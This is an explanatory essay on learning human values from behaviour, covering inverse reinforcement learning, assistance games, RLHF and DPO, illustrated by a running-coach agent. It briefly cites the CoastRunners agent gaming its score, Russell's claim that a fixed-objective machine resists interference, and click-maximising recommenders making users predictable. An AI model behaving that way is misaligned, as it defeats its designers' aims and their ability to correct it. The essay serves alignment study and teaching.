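# Learning human values from behaviour, and its limits for AI agents that help people change

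## Alignment, behavioural data and agents that help people change

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what the people they serve want or need. In value learning, one of the main approaches, designers have a system infer what people want from evidence about them instead of specifying its aims in advance. The evidence is usually behaviour, such as the actions people take, the options they pick and the ratings they give. This evidence is plentiful, but it is harder to use when the system's job is to help someone change their behaviour. For example, a person who installs an app to take up running has a long record of not running, from which the system could wrongly infer that she doesn't want to run.

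### The case against hand-written objectives

AI systems that learn by trial and error are usually given their objective as a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation or action a number for how desirable it is. The system learns a policy, a rule for which action to take in each situation, and training favours policies that collect more reward. An example in Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) makes the difference between the two clear. The designers of an agent that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners wanted it to finish the race, but they used the score as its reward function. The agent learned to go round in circles forever, which earned a high score without finishing the race.

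Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the best-known advocate of value learning, thinks that failures like this come from the way the whole field builds its systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he describes a "standard model" in which people supply the objective and the machine does the rest. That can work on a simulated chessboard. In the real world, he argues, there is very little chance that anyone will specify an objective completely and correctly, and greater capability makes the error worse, because a capable machine with a fixed objective will also resist interference with it. His main present-day example is the software that selects content on social media. Told to maximise clicks, it can learn to make its users more predictable clickers. (The support he cites for this is a magazine article of which he was a co-author, so it is better to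 take it as a plausible mechanism than as a measured effect.)

Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), observes that people asked what they want from a self-driving car will answer "collision avoidance". A car designed only to avoid collisions drives too slowly, brakes until its passengers feel sick, and stops in a San Francisco street for a plastic bag. A coaching app can fail in the same way. If its designer gives the agent one point for every run logged, a run on a sprained ankle earns as much as any other, unless the designer thought to exclude such runs beforehand.

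Russell's alternative, set out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed actions, is one technique that fits this programme.

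The uncertainty matters because it gives the machine a reason to defer to people. Quanta Magazine describes a small model of this, the off-switch game. A robot must decide whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. The room's value to her is between −40 and +60, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0. A robot that acts on the average books the room. A robot that asks first does better, because Harriet will veto bookings that would leave her worse off. If every value in the range is equally likely, she says yes 60% of the time, with an average gain of 30, so asking is worth 18 on average, compared with 10 for booking without asking.

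But the result depends on Harriet knowing her own payoffs and answering yes or no accordingly, as she does in the basic version of such games. This assumption may not hold if she has asked for help with exercise and then dismisses the evening's reminder. Her refusal may mean that she does not want to run, or it may be the habit she wanted help with. Russell notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that researchers have extended the model to people who are imperfectly rational and to people who do not know their own preferences.

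### What counts as behaviour

Behavioural data are records of what people do, such as a music service's log of the songs a listener has played. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) surveys the kinds of human behaviour from which researchers have tried to infer rewards. These include demonstrating a task, choosing between two options, pushing a robot off its course and switching it off. A tidy row of shoes by the front door also counts, because someone arranged them. The paper treats the sentence "Do not go over the water" as a choice from all the things the speaker could have said, so a robot can learn from it much as it would from a push.

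Economists and psychologists distinguish between revealed and stated preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define a revealed preference as one that an observer infers from a person's choices and a stated preference as one that the person reports when asked. A listener who puts on jazz instead of the news reveals a preference for jazz. If she writes on a feedback form that she would like to hear more news, she states a preference for news. Both kinds of evidence are imperfect, because people choose with limited time and knowledge, and they do not always answer honestly or give the same answer when the wording of the question changes. Ratings are hard to classify, because giving a song four stars is both an action and a statement about the song.

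Franklin and colleagues report that operators of recommender systems have widely dropped users' ratings of content as an input, because ratings were worse at predicting what users would do. Predictive accuracy is a sensible test for a company that earns money from clicks, but it is close to the wrong one for an agent that is supposed to help someone take up running, since the safest prediction about a person who has never run is that she won't run tonight.

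A prediction of this sort leaves out what economists call normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes these from revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of the person's observed actions. Treating the two as the same often does no harm, but the paper lists five things that make a gap more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. Its evidence comes from savings and investment, so applying it to exercise is a guess. The guess is plausible because a new runner has little experience of running, and she makes the effort months before she gets the benefit.

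### Behaviour support agents

A behaviour support agent is software that helps a user adopt or keep up behaviour the user wants. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of agents that remind people to take their medicine, help them eat more healthily or coach them on well-being. Each agent needs a user model, which is whatever it stores about the user's goals, values, habits and circumstances. The user provides some of this information directly, for instance through a questionnaire, and the agent infers some from data.

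*Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026), a doctoral thesis that continues this work, places such agents within the transtheoretical model, which describes behaviour change in five stages. In pre-contemplation, a person is not yet thinking of changing. Contemplation and preparation follow, then action, when the person makes the change, and maintenance, when the person tries to keep it up. Chen uses "support" to mean help during action and maintenance. By then the user has decided to change, but her record at the start of the action stage consists almost entirely of the old behaviour, and during maintenance it contains lapses.

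The methods that work in this field also depend on somebody having set a goal. Chen cites a meta-analysis of 122 healthy eating and physical activity programmes, which found that those combining self-monitoring with goal setting and feedback changed behaviour more than those without that combination. This kind of feedback compares a record of behaviour with a target, and the target can't come from the record itself.

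In a hypothetical case, Ana asks an agent to help her run every weekday evening for four weeks. She runs on 5 of the 20 evenings.

### What the agent could align with

How Ana's agent should interpret this depends on what it is meant to serve. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system might align with, and the agent would act differently under most of them.

| Align with | The agent does | For Ana |
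|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the user literally tells it to do | Prompt a run on all 20 evenings, whatever her state of health |
| Expressed intentions | what the user means by the instruction | Help her to run regularly, and let her off when she has a fever |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour suggests she prefers | Leave her in peace on most evenings |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and well informed | Perhaps keep the plan, perhaps replace it with one she would have chosen had she known how hard five runs a week would be |
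| Interests or well-being | what is objectively best for her | Look after her health, possibly with rest days she never asked for |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Hold her to her resolution, or respect her freedom to drop it, depending on those values |

Chen and colleagues use a shorter version with five entries, leaving out informed preferences. For many products, the differences between the entries hardly matter. Someone who asks a navigation app for the way to the station normally wants to go there, does so, and is no worse off for it. But Ana's instruction and her revealed preference, read in the simplest way, disagree on 15 evenings out of 20.

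Gabriel grants that revealed preferences have advantages. The data are available, economists have studied the method closely, and an agent that watches behaviour can react in real time without waiting for instructions. He also raises several objections, some of which apply to Ana. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future steeply. They also adapt their wants to their expectations, so a person used to very little may ask for very little. And choices give information only about situations that people encounter. Ana has never had an evening on which running was already a habit, so none of her choices shows how she would like that.

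Gabriel's other options have problems too. To work out an informed preference, someone has to correct the preferences they observe, and the correction does not itself come from observation. Appealing to Ana's interests would stop the agent from encouraging her to hurt herself, but it would not settle what the agent is entitled to do to her for her own good. Gabriel favours values, meaning principles that people could endorse after reflection and that leave room for both direction by the user and objective limits. This reflects an old philosophical point that nobody can derive what ought to happen purely from what does happen, which includes people's existing choices. Ana's staying in on 15 evenings implies nothing about what her agent should do until someone adds a premise about what those evenings are evidence of.

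*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) counts Russell among those who would align AI with human preferences, possibly by means of inverse reinforcement learning. Russell treats behaviour as evidence of people's preferences, but he does not hold that whatever people do is what they want. He told Quanta Magazine that his programme faces two major challenges: behaviour is so far from rational that the true underlying preferences may be very hard to reconstruct, and preferences change. An objection to his approach therefore has to show that preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour, not just that the two differ.

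### The claim

Chen and colleagues object that most current work on alignment learns what people value from behavioural data, which reflect past and current behaviour and do not account for behaviour that the user wants but does not yet manage. Since a behaviour support agent exists to help with that missing behaviour, they propose that it should talk to its user instead. They also criticise data-driven methods for other reasons, including that the resulting models are opaque and that a company can use the same techniques to steer users for its own ends. Only the objection about past and current behaviour applies specifically to agents that help people change.

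*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the claim some support as a description of the field, since it likewise finds that efforts to align AI rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. The part about the data is harder to assess. All records describe the past, but they can still guide decisions about the future, as a doctor's notes help her decide what to do next. The interesting question is whether we can infer from what a person has done that she wants something she has not done.

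In robotics, an algorithm can sometimes learn what people are aiming for even when their behaviour falls short of it. Quanta Magazine describes one called Bayesian T-REX, from Scott Niekum's group at the University of Texas at Austin, which can work out the aim of an Atari game from a set of human demonstrations, even if none of them is perfect. It can do this because the demonstrations are ranked from worse to better, and it looks for whatever becomes more common as the performances improve. To do the same for Ana, someone would have to say that the 5 evenings with a run were the good ones. Without a ranking, an algorithm that looks for the typical evening will find one without a run.

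The objection also depends on what "behavioural data" covers. In Jeon and colleagues' broad usage, Ana's request to the agent is behaviour too, a past event that carries information about the future she wants. The objection holds only if behavioural data means runs, skipped evenings and dismissed reminders, and excludes what she said when she signed up. Chen and colleagues clearly intend this narrower meaning. But the disagreement with Russell is then partly about which behaviour to trust, and how much, when what a person says conflicts with what she does.

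Ana's record of 5 runs in 20 evenings is compatible with several explanations, and what her agent should do depends on which is true. Chen and colleagues treat a gap between actual and desired behaviour as one kind of misalignment, and they allow that it can mean two different things. Ana may still want what she asked for and need more help, or a different kind of help. Or her goal may have changed since she set it. The plan may also have been wrong from the first day, because five runs a week is too much for her or because she really wanted company or better sleep. Or she may like her evenings at home more than she likes running, whatever she told the agent. If she still wants what she asked for, the agent should step up its support. If her goal has changed or the plan was wrong, it should revise the plan or ask what she is really after. If she prefers her evenings at home, it should probably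 leave her alone.

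## Inferring a reward function from observed actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Given Ana's 20 evenings, an IRL algorithm returns a number for how much she likes running compared with staying in. That number depends on what Ana did and on the algorithm's assumptions about how she chooses.

### The set-up

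Most work on IRL describes the situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives a standard definition. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount rate that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there.

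An IRL algorithm receives all of this except the reward function. Instead, it gets demonstrations, which are records of the states a person was in and what she did in each one. The simplest MDP for Ana has one state, a weekday evening, and two actions, running and staying in. A richer one would include the weather, how tired she is and how fit she has become.

The algorithm also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's wants produce her actions. The simplest is that she always takes the best available action, the one with the highest total value, written Q. This total is the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow if she acts as well as possible afterwards. The later rewards matter in Ana's case because they make up most of the reward from a run.

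### Rewards that make the observed actions optimal

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally. This means that in every state, the expected long-term reward (Q-value) of the action she takes is at least as high as that of every alternative. Each comparison gives an inequality that the unknown rewards must satisfy, and any reward function that satisfies all of them is a possible answer.

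Many reward functions can explain the same observed actions. Mario Martin points out in lecture slides on the method that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. In Martin's account, one version maximises the gap between the best and second-best action while either penalising large rewards or capping them. A computer can solve the resulting problem quickly by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

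The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* lists three algorithms. Two of them need the demonstrator's complete policy, one for a small set of states and one for a possibly infinite set. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is closer to what anyone has in practice. In all three, the rule for choosing among candidates is a convention and carries no information about the demonstrator. (Later work has proved how much of the reward function stays undetermined even with unlimited data.)

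Ana's record shows another problem with assuming optimal behaviour. If every evening is the same state and she always takes the best action, she can run on some evenings and stay in on others only if the two actions are exactly equally good. The algorithm would conclude this whether she ran on 5 evenings or 19. To learn more from the record, the designer must either describe the evenings in more detail or allow for Ana making mistakes.

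### Matching features

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to get useful behaviour without identifying the true reward function. Their motivating example was driving, which involves trading off speed, following distance, lane position and many other factors. Both of them could drive, but they doubted that they could write down how much weight each factor should get.

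"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit something. For any given weights, a policy's value then depends only on its feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature it produces. If a learner's policy nearly matches the expert's feature expectations, it scores nearly as well as the expert's under any weights of bounded size, including the unknown true ones.

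The algorithm looks for such a policy in a loop:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

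At the end, the designer inspects the collection and picks a policy, or mixes several at random so that their average features come close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations needed to guarantee a given accuracy depends on the number of features, not the number of states. In their tests on a simulated 128-by-128 grid, the method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than a learner that copied the expert's action in familiar squares and moved at random elsewhere.

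They also built a simulated motorway on which the learner's car travels faster than all the others. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned to drive in a way that looked like each one. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many other cars as possible. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 for the careful style and +0.234 for the nasty one. The algorithm takes the demonstrator's driving as the standard, so it has no way to treat the nasty demonstration as a bad one.

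Applying feature matching to Ana's evenings gives a policy of going for a run one evening in four. This accurately copies her behaviour, but she didn't install the agent to imitate her.

### Noisy choices, and a first estimate for Ana

The usual way to allow for mistakes is the noisy-rational model, in which a person chooses better options more often but not always. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its Q, multiplied by a number β that expresses how reliable the person is. For Ana's choice this gives

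P(run) = exp(β·Q(run)) / [exp(β·Q(run)) + exp(β·Q(stay in))]

When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she makes fewer and fewer mistakes. With the noise scale set to 1, so that β drops out, the odds of running are exp(Q(run) − Q(stay in)). Taking logarithms turns this round:

Q(run) − Q(stay in) = ln(5/15) ≈ −1.1

If staying in counts as 0, running is worth −1.1, so the algorithm infers that Ana prefers the sofa. Twenty evenings is a small sample, but the usual 95% interval runs from about −2.1 to −0.1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. A different noise scale wouldn't rescue her plan either. With β at 2 the estimate is −0.55 and with β at 0.5 it is −2.2, and it stays negative for any positive value. (A model in which people make systematic mistakes, for instance by giving too much weight to tonight's effort, could change the sign.)

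Suppose the agent optimises this reward, and a reminder would raise the chance that Ana runs from 25% to 40%. The reminder would lower the expected value of the evening from −0.27 to −0.44, so the agent stops sending reminders. If it could decide for her, it would keep her at home on all 20 evenings, so she would run less than she did by herself. Telling the agent that exercise has later benefits doesn't help, because Q already includes later rewards. Under the model's assumptions, Ana has already taken her future fitness into account and decided that running isn't worth the trouble.

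Ramachandran and Amir use Bayes' theorem to infer a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. Their algorithm starts with a prior, a probability for each possible reward function before any observation, and raises the probability of reward functions that make the observed actions likely. They show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case, equivalent to picking the most probable reward function under one particular prior, when the demonstrator is optimal and her whole policy is known. In tests with simulated agents, the Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's were.

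A designer could use a prior to represent what Ana said when she signed up, but four weeks of ordinary behaviour can outweigh it. Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses: running is worth 1 more to her than staying in, or 1 less. Under the noisy-rational model with β at 1, each evening with a run multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by e, about 2.7, and each evening without one divides them by the same amount. Ana has ten more evenings without a run than with one, so her record shifts the odds against the first hypothesis by a factor of about 22,000. Even if the designer trusts her request enough to start at 99 to 1 in favour, the agent ends up at about 220 to 1 against.

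For this calculation, Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise her reward, not exploring to find out what she likes. They also assume that she follows a stationary policy, which does not change over time or in response to earlier steps. These assumptions are reasonable for an expert who has finished learning a task. They do not hold for Ana, who is trying something new and has asked for help in changing her policy. In particular, her 15 evenings at home may all have one cause, such as a bad month at work, which would make them much weaker evidence than 15 independent choices.

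### Whole paths, and a case where it works

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the exponential formula to whole paths instead of single actions. They start, as Abbeel and Ng do, from the requirement that the model's average features should match those in the demonstrations. Many probability distributions over paths would satisfy this. They choose the one with maximum entropy, which means the one that commits itself to no preference beyond those the features require. It has the form

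P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z

where f counts the features along the path, θ holds the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the version for environments in which actions have predictable results. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path that is better by one unit is about 2.7 times as likely. To fit θ, the algorithm compares the features of the demonstrated paths with those the model currently predicts. If drivers use more motorway than the model expects, it raises the weight on motorway, and it goes on adjusting until the two agree.

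The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole paths, so its predictions can differ from those of a noisy-rational model applied at each junction. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and at the first junction one branch leads to a single route while the other later splits into two. The noisy-rational model gives the first route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, only because of where the road forks. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Ana makes only one choice per evening, so both models give −1.1.

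Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS records from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and modelled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states. The features included road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

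| Model | Average share of the route's distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum-margin planning, an earlier IRL method | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Noisy-rational choice at each junction | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum-entropy model did best on both measures, but by a modest margin. A model that assumed only that drivers take the fastest route would already have predicted 72% of the distance. IRL added finer detail, such as how many extra seconds of driving these drivers would accept to avoid a particular kind of turn.

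Behaviour is a good guide to preferences here mostly because of the drivers' circumstances, not the algorithm. The drivers know the city, make the same kind of choice many times a day, and find out within minutes whether a route was slow. We don't need to assume that they want to take one route but keep taking another. The experiment measures only prediction, and the preferences it recovers are the drivers', which may differ from those of a passenger concerned about the fare. Still, these are very nearly the right preferences to learn for advising another driver on a route.

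In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same group used the taxi data to infer a driver's destination from the part of the route already driven. This task bears more directly on Chen and colleagues' objection that behavioural data reflect only the past and present. The method finds destinations that would make the turns so far sensible, so it can infer that a driver is heading to the airport before the record includes an arrival there. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that past behaviour can never reveal an unrealised aim. Behaviour can reveal one when the person's steps lead towards it, but on three evenings out of four Ana's steps don't.

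### Copying a skill and finding out what someone wants

Researchers use IRL for two different purposes, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation learning from efforts to understand someone's preferences. In imitation learning, it doesn't fundamentally matter whether the learned reward matches the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as it helps the system do the task. When the aim is to understand someone's preferences, the learned reward has to match them.

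Abbeel and Ng's method is a form of imitation, and they say that it need not recover the expert's true reward function. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the method as a system with two parts. One part looks for a test that distinguishes the human expert from every policy found so far, and the other looks for a policy that passes the test as the human. The "reward function" is this test, and it can distinguish the expert from those policies very well while bearing no relation to what the expert cares about.

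The usual reason for inferring rewards instead of just copying behaviour is that rewards carry over to new situations. Ramachandran and Amir argue that someone who knows the reward function can compute a new policy when the environment changes, whereas a copied policy covers only the old environment. A parking robot that has learned how bad it is to scrape a door can cope with a car park it has never seen. But a wrong reward also carries over, which makes its errors worse. A copy of Ana runs on 5 evenings in 20, as she does, but an agent that takes −1.1 as her real preference applies it everywhere. It might decline, on her behalf, a friend's invitation to a weekend run.

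Most of the evidence for IRL comes from tests of how well it imitates behaviour, or from simulated people whose rewards the experimenter has chosen. Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to compare with in their driving simulation, so they could report only that the driving styles looked right. Ramachandran and Amir could measure the error in their estimates because they had generated both the rewards and the agents that pursued them. To check a preference inferred from a real person's behaviour, a researcher needs other evidence of what that person wants, and usually has to ask them.

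### Assistance games

In all the methods so far, the person acts and the algorithm only observes. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which both act. Such models are now usually called assistance games. A human and an agent share an environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The agent starts with a prior over possible reward functions, and anything the human does may be evidence about which one is correct. The off-switch game with Harriet and the hotel room is a smaller, related model.

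An assistance game changes how the agent should act when it is uncertain about the reward. For Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir prove that an agent that must choose a policy with no chance to learn more should act on the average of the rewards it considers possible. In an assistance game, the agent can expect further evidence, so it may do better to ask first, as the robot does with Harriet, to wait, or to try something easy to reverse.

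In an assistance game, the human's behaviour changes too, because she knows that an agent designed to help her is observing her. Suppose that Ana is tired and a run tonight would reduce her comfort by 2 units. If she skips again, she knows the agent will stop sending reminders, which are worth 5 units to her over the next month. She would stay in if nobody were watching. In the game she goes for the run, because the reminders are worth more to her than the lost comfort, and her choice gives the agent evidence about what she wants. A good teacher does much the same when she exaggerates a movement so that a pupil can see it. This addresses a weakness of passive observation, since the action that is best in the moment is often not the most informative.

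But Ana still sends the right signal only if she can make herself run on a tired evening for the sake of a benefit next month, and if she could do that reliably, she would hardly need the agent. Sending a message takes less effort, and an assistance game can include messages among her actions. The agent still has to decide how much weight to give a message against 15 evenings at home, and for that it needs a behavioural model. With the noisy-rational model from the two-hypothesis example, it would be over 99% sure by the end of the month that she dislikes running, and would expect to gain little from asking her. A wrong behavioural model can therefore quickly remove the uncertainty that protects Ana.

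The basic form of the game also keeps the assumption that the human has a fixed reward function for the agent to discover. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that assuming people have a utility function (a single numerical scale for how good outcomes are) already takes a position on what values are like, and that this position is false because liberty, mercy, loyalty and other values have no common measure. This is a serious objection to an agent meant to serve someone's values as a whole, but it seems less pressing for a choice between a run and an evening on the sofa. Even if Ana has a reward function, the agent can get it wrong by misreading how she acts on it.

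### Recent work

Some current research tries to reduce the computation that older methods need. Bayesian IRL is slow because the algorithm must solve the MDP for each candidate reward function before it can compute how well that candidate fits. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, saves computation by reusing the last solution when it moves to a neighbouring candidate. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a successor called ValueWalk and compares it with PolicyWalk, two imitation learners and a more scalable Bayesian method on several control tasks. This work makes inference faster but does not address which behavioural model to use.

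In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They think no behavioural model will ever be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Route choice in a familiar city may be one of the narrowest domains that is still useful.

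Some 2026 proposals for aligning large AI systems also use IRL, to produce a reward function that people can inspect. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the usual form of the problem, in which the algorithm looks for the reward function that best separates the expert from the strongest competing policy. The algorithm has to recompute that policy repeatedly, which ties the learned reward to one particular learner. They propose to learn the reward directly from expert data, by scoring how consistent a situation is with what experts do, and to keep it as a separate component that people can audit, correct and reuse. They presented the design at a conference track for speculative ideas and did not test it in the paper.

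In a behaviour support agent, the proposal's score for consistency with the expert's data would make things worse. If the "expert" is Ana, a quiet evening at home scores highest. But she can also open and edit the reward function, which could help. Her correction would overrule the score directly, instead of counting as one more observation against fifteen.

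## Learning from comparisons, ratings and everyday use

In preference learning, developers of language models show people two replies, ask which is better, and train the model to write more replies like the ones people pick. They use this method more often than IRL, and rarely infer a reward function from what users do. Preference learning avoids one weakness of Ana's record, which shows only what she did on 20 evenings. She can compare two training plans without having followed either.

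*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version for Atari games and simple simulated robots. People watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and picked the better one. They could also call the clips equally good or decline to compare them. The researchers dropped the pairs that people declined to compare.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn such choices into numbers, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every option a score r and assumes that

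P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one will beat the other. The formula is also the noisy-rational model that gave −1.1 for Ana's evenings, applied to judgements instead of actions.

Suppose that Ana has skipped a run and a designer has drafted three messages for the agent to send. Message A tells her that she has earned a rest. Message B asks whether she could manage ten minutes tomorrow at six. Message C points out that she has missed three runs in a row. The designer shows pairs of messages to a panel, whose members prefer A to B in 80 of 100 comparisons and B to C in 60 of 90. This gives

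r_A − r_B = ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39

r_B − r_C = ln(60/30) ≈ 0.69

If C's score is set to 0, B scores 0.69 and A scores 2.08. The formula predicts that people would prefer A to C 89% of the time, although nobody has compared those two. The prediction relies on all the judgements fitting on a single scale. If the panel preferred C to A, no three scores could reproduce the results.

The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 10 to all three scores changes none of the predictions, so the comparisons can't show whether any of the messages is worth sending. If Ana would rather hear nothing after a skipped run, the designer will learn this only by including silence as an option.

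### Training a model against the scores

A language model can write far more replies than people can compare, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score. For each comparison, training applies a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability, calculated from the two scores, of the choice the person made. A reward model that scores messages A and B equally gets an average penalty of 0.69. A gap of 1.39 between the scores gives the lowest possible average, 0.50.

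The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce replies that score highly. They subtract a penalty from the score as the model moves away from the one they started with, because the reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those that people compared. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

If λ is the strength of the second penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(r/λ). An agent that begins by sending the three messages equally often would end up like this:

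| Penalty strength λ | A: rest | B: ten minutes tomorrow | C: three missed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.1 | almost always | about once in a million messages | practically never |

With a weak penalty, training leaves a model that almost never produces B, even though one judgement in five favoured B over A. The panel judged which message was better to read, so the data also don't show which one would get Ana to leave the house.

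Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good replies, which the researchers used for supervised training. The contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, since an ordering of nine replies contains 36 pairs. The contractors preferred the replies of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3.

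The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' choices and tested them on those of others. The models predicted 69.6% of the new contractors' choices, compared with 72.4% for the contractors in the training data, so they work quite well for contractors they weren't trained on. It is harder to tell whether they also predict what users prefer, because the contractors hadn't written most of the prompts and had to guess what the writers wanted.

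### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF is awkward to run because developers have to train several networks and keep generating new replies during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

The method starts from the rule that the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/λ), with a further factor to make the probabilities add up to 1. Read backwards, the rule says what reward a given policy would be optimal for:

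r(reply) = λ · ln[π(reply) / π₀(reply)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting model. The last term takes a great deal of computation, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt. Developers can then adjust the language model directly until the reward differences implied by its probabilities match people's choices.

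In the example, with λ at 1 and only messages A and B, the agent begins by sending each message 50% of the time. The implied difference in reward is 0, which predicts that people will choose A half of the time. Training raises the probability of A until the agent sends it 80% of the time. The implied difference is then ln(0.8/0.5) − ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 1.39, the same as before. Training makes the largest corrections for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

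Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this shortcut doesn't restrict which preferences a model can represent. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed RLHF at summarising and at answering single questions. DPO takes less computation to train but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption about how people judge. If the panel likes comforting messages too much, DPO will learn that preference just as RLHF would.

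### What a comparison is evidence of

A comparison is best seen as something between observed behaviour and a statement. Jeon and colleagues count it as behaviour, but a person makes a comparison only because someone has asked her to, and nothing happens to her as a result. In this respect it is more like a survey answer. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns GPT-3 with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

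The wording of the question therefore matters more than it does for a taxi driver's route. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when judging replies for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same pair of replies could get opposite verdicts. A designer could ask Ana which message she would rather receive tonight, or which one she will be glad to have received in a month. The Bradley-Terry model would process both sets of answers the same way, but only the second question is about the behaviour she wants to reach.

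This weakens the objection that behavioural data describe only the past. Ana can say that she prefers a plan of three short runs to one of five long ones, although she has never kept to either. She also makes the judgement without having to put her shoes on. That may free it from tonight's tiredness, or it may just make it easy to say something she won't act on. (Which of these happens more often is an empirical matter, and tests that compare people's words with their choices are the way to settle it.)

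### Hearts and goodbyes

Paid comparisons are expensive and come from people other than the users. A product in daily use collects other evidence at almost no cost. Users click, press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, edit a draft, repeat a request or write to complain. Recommender systems have long learned from clicks, views and likes, but such signals can be ambiguous. If Ana asks her agent for a stretching routine twice in one week, the first routine may have been useless, or she may have liked it and want another.

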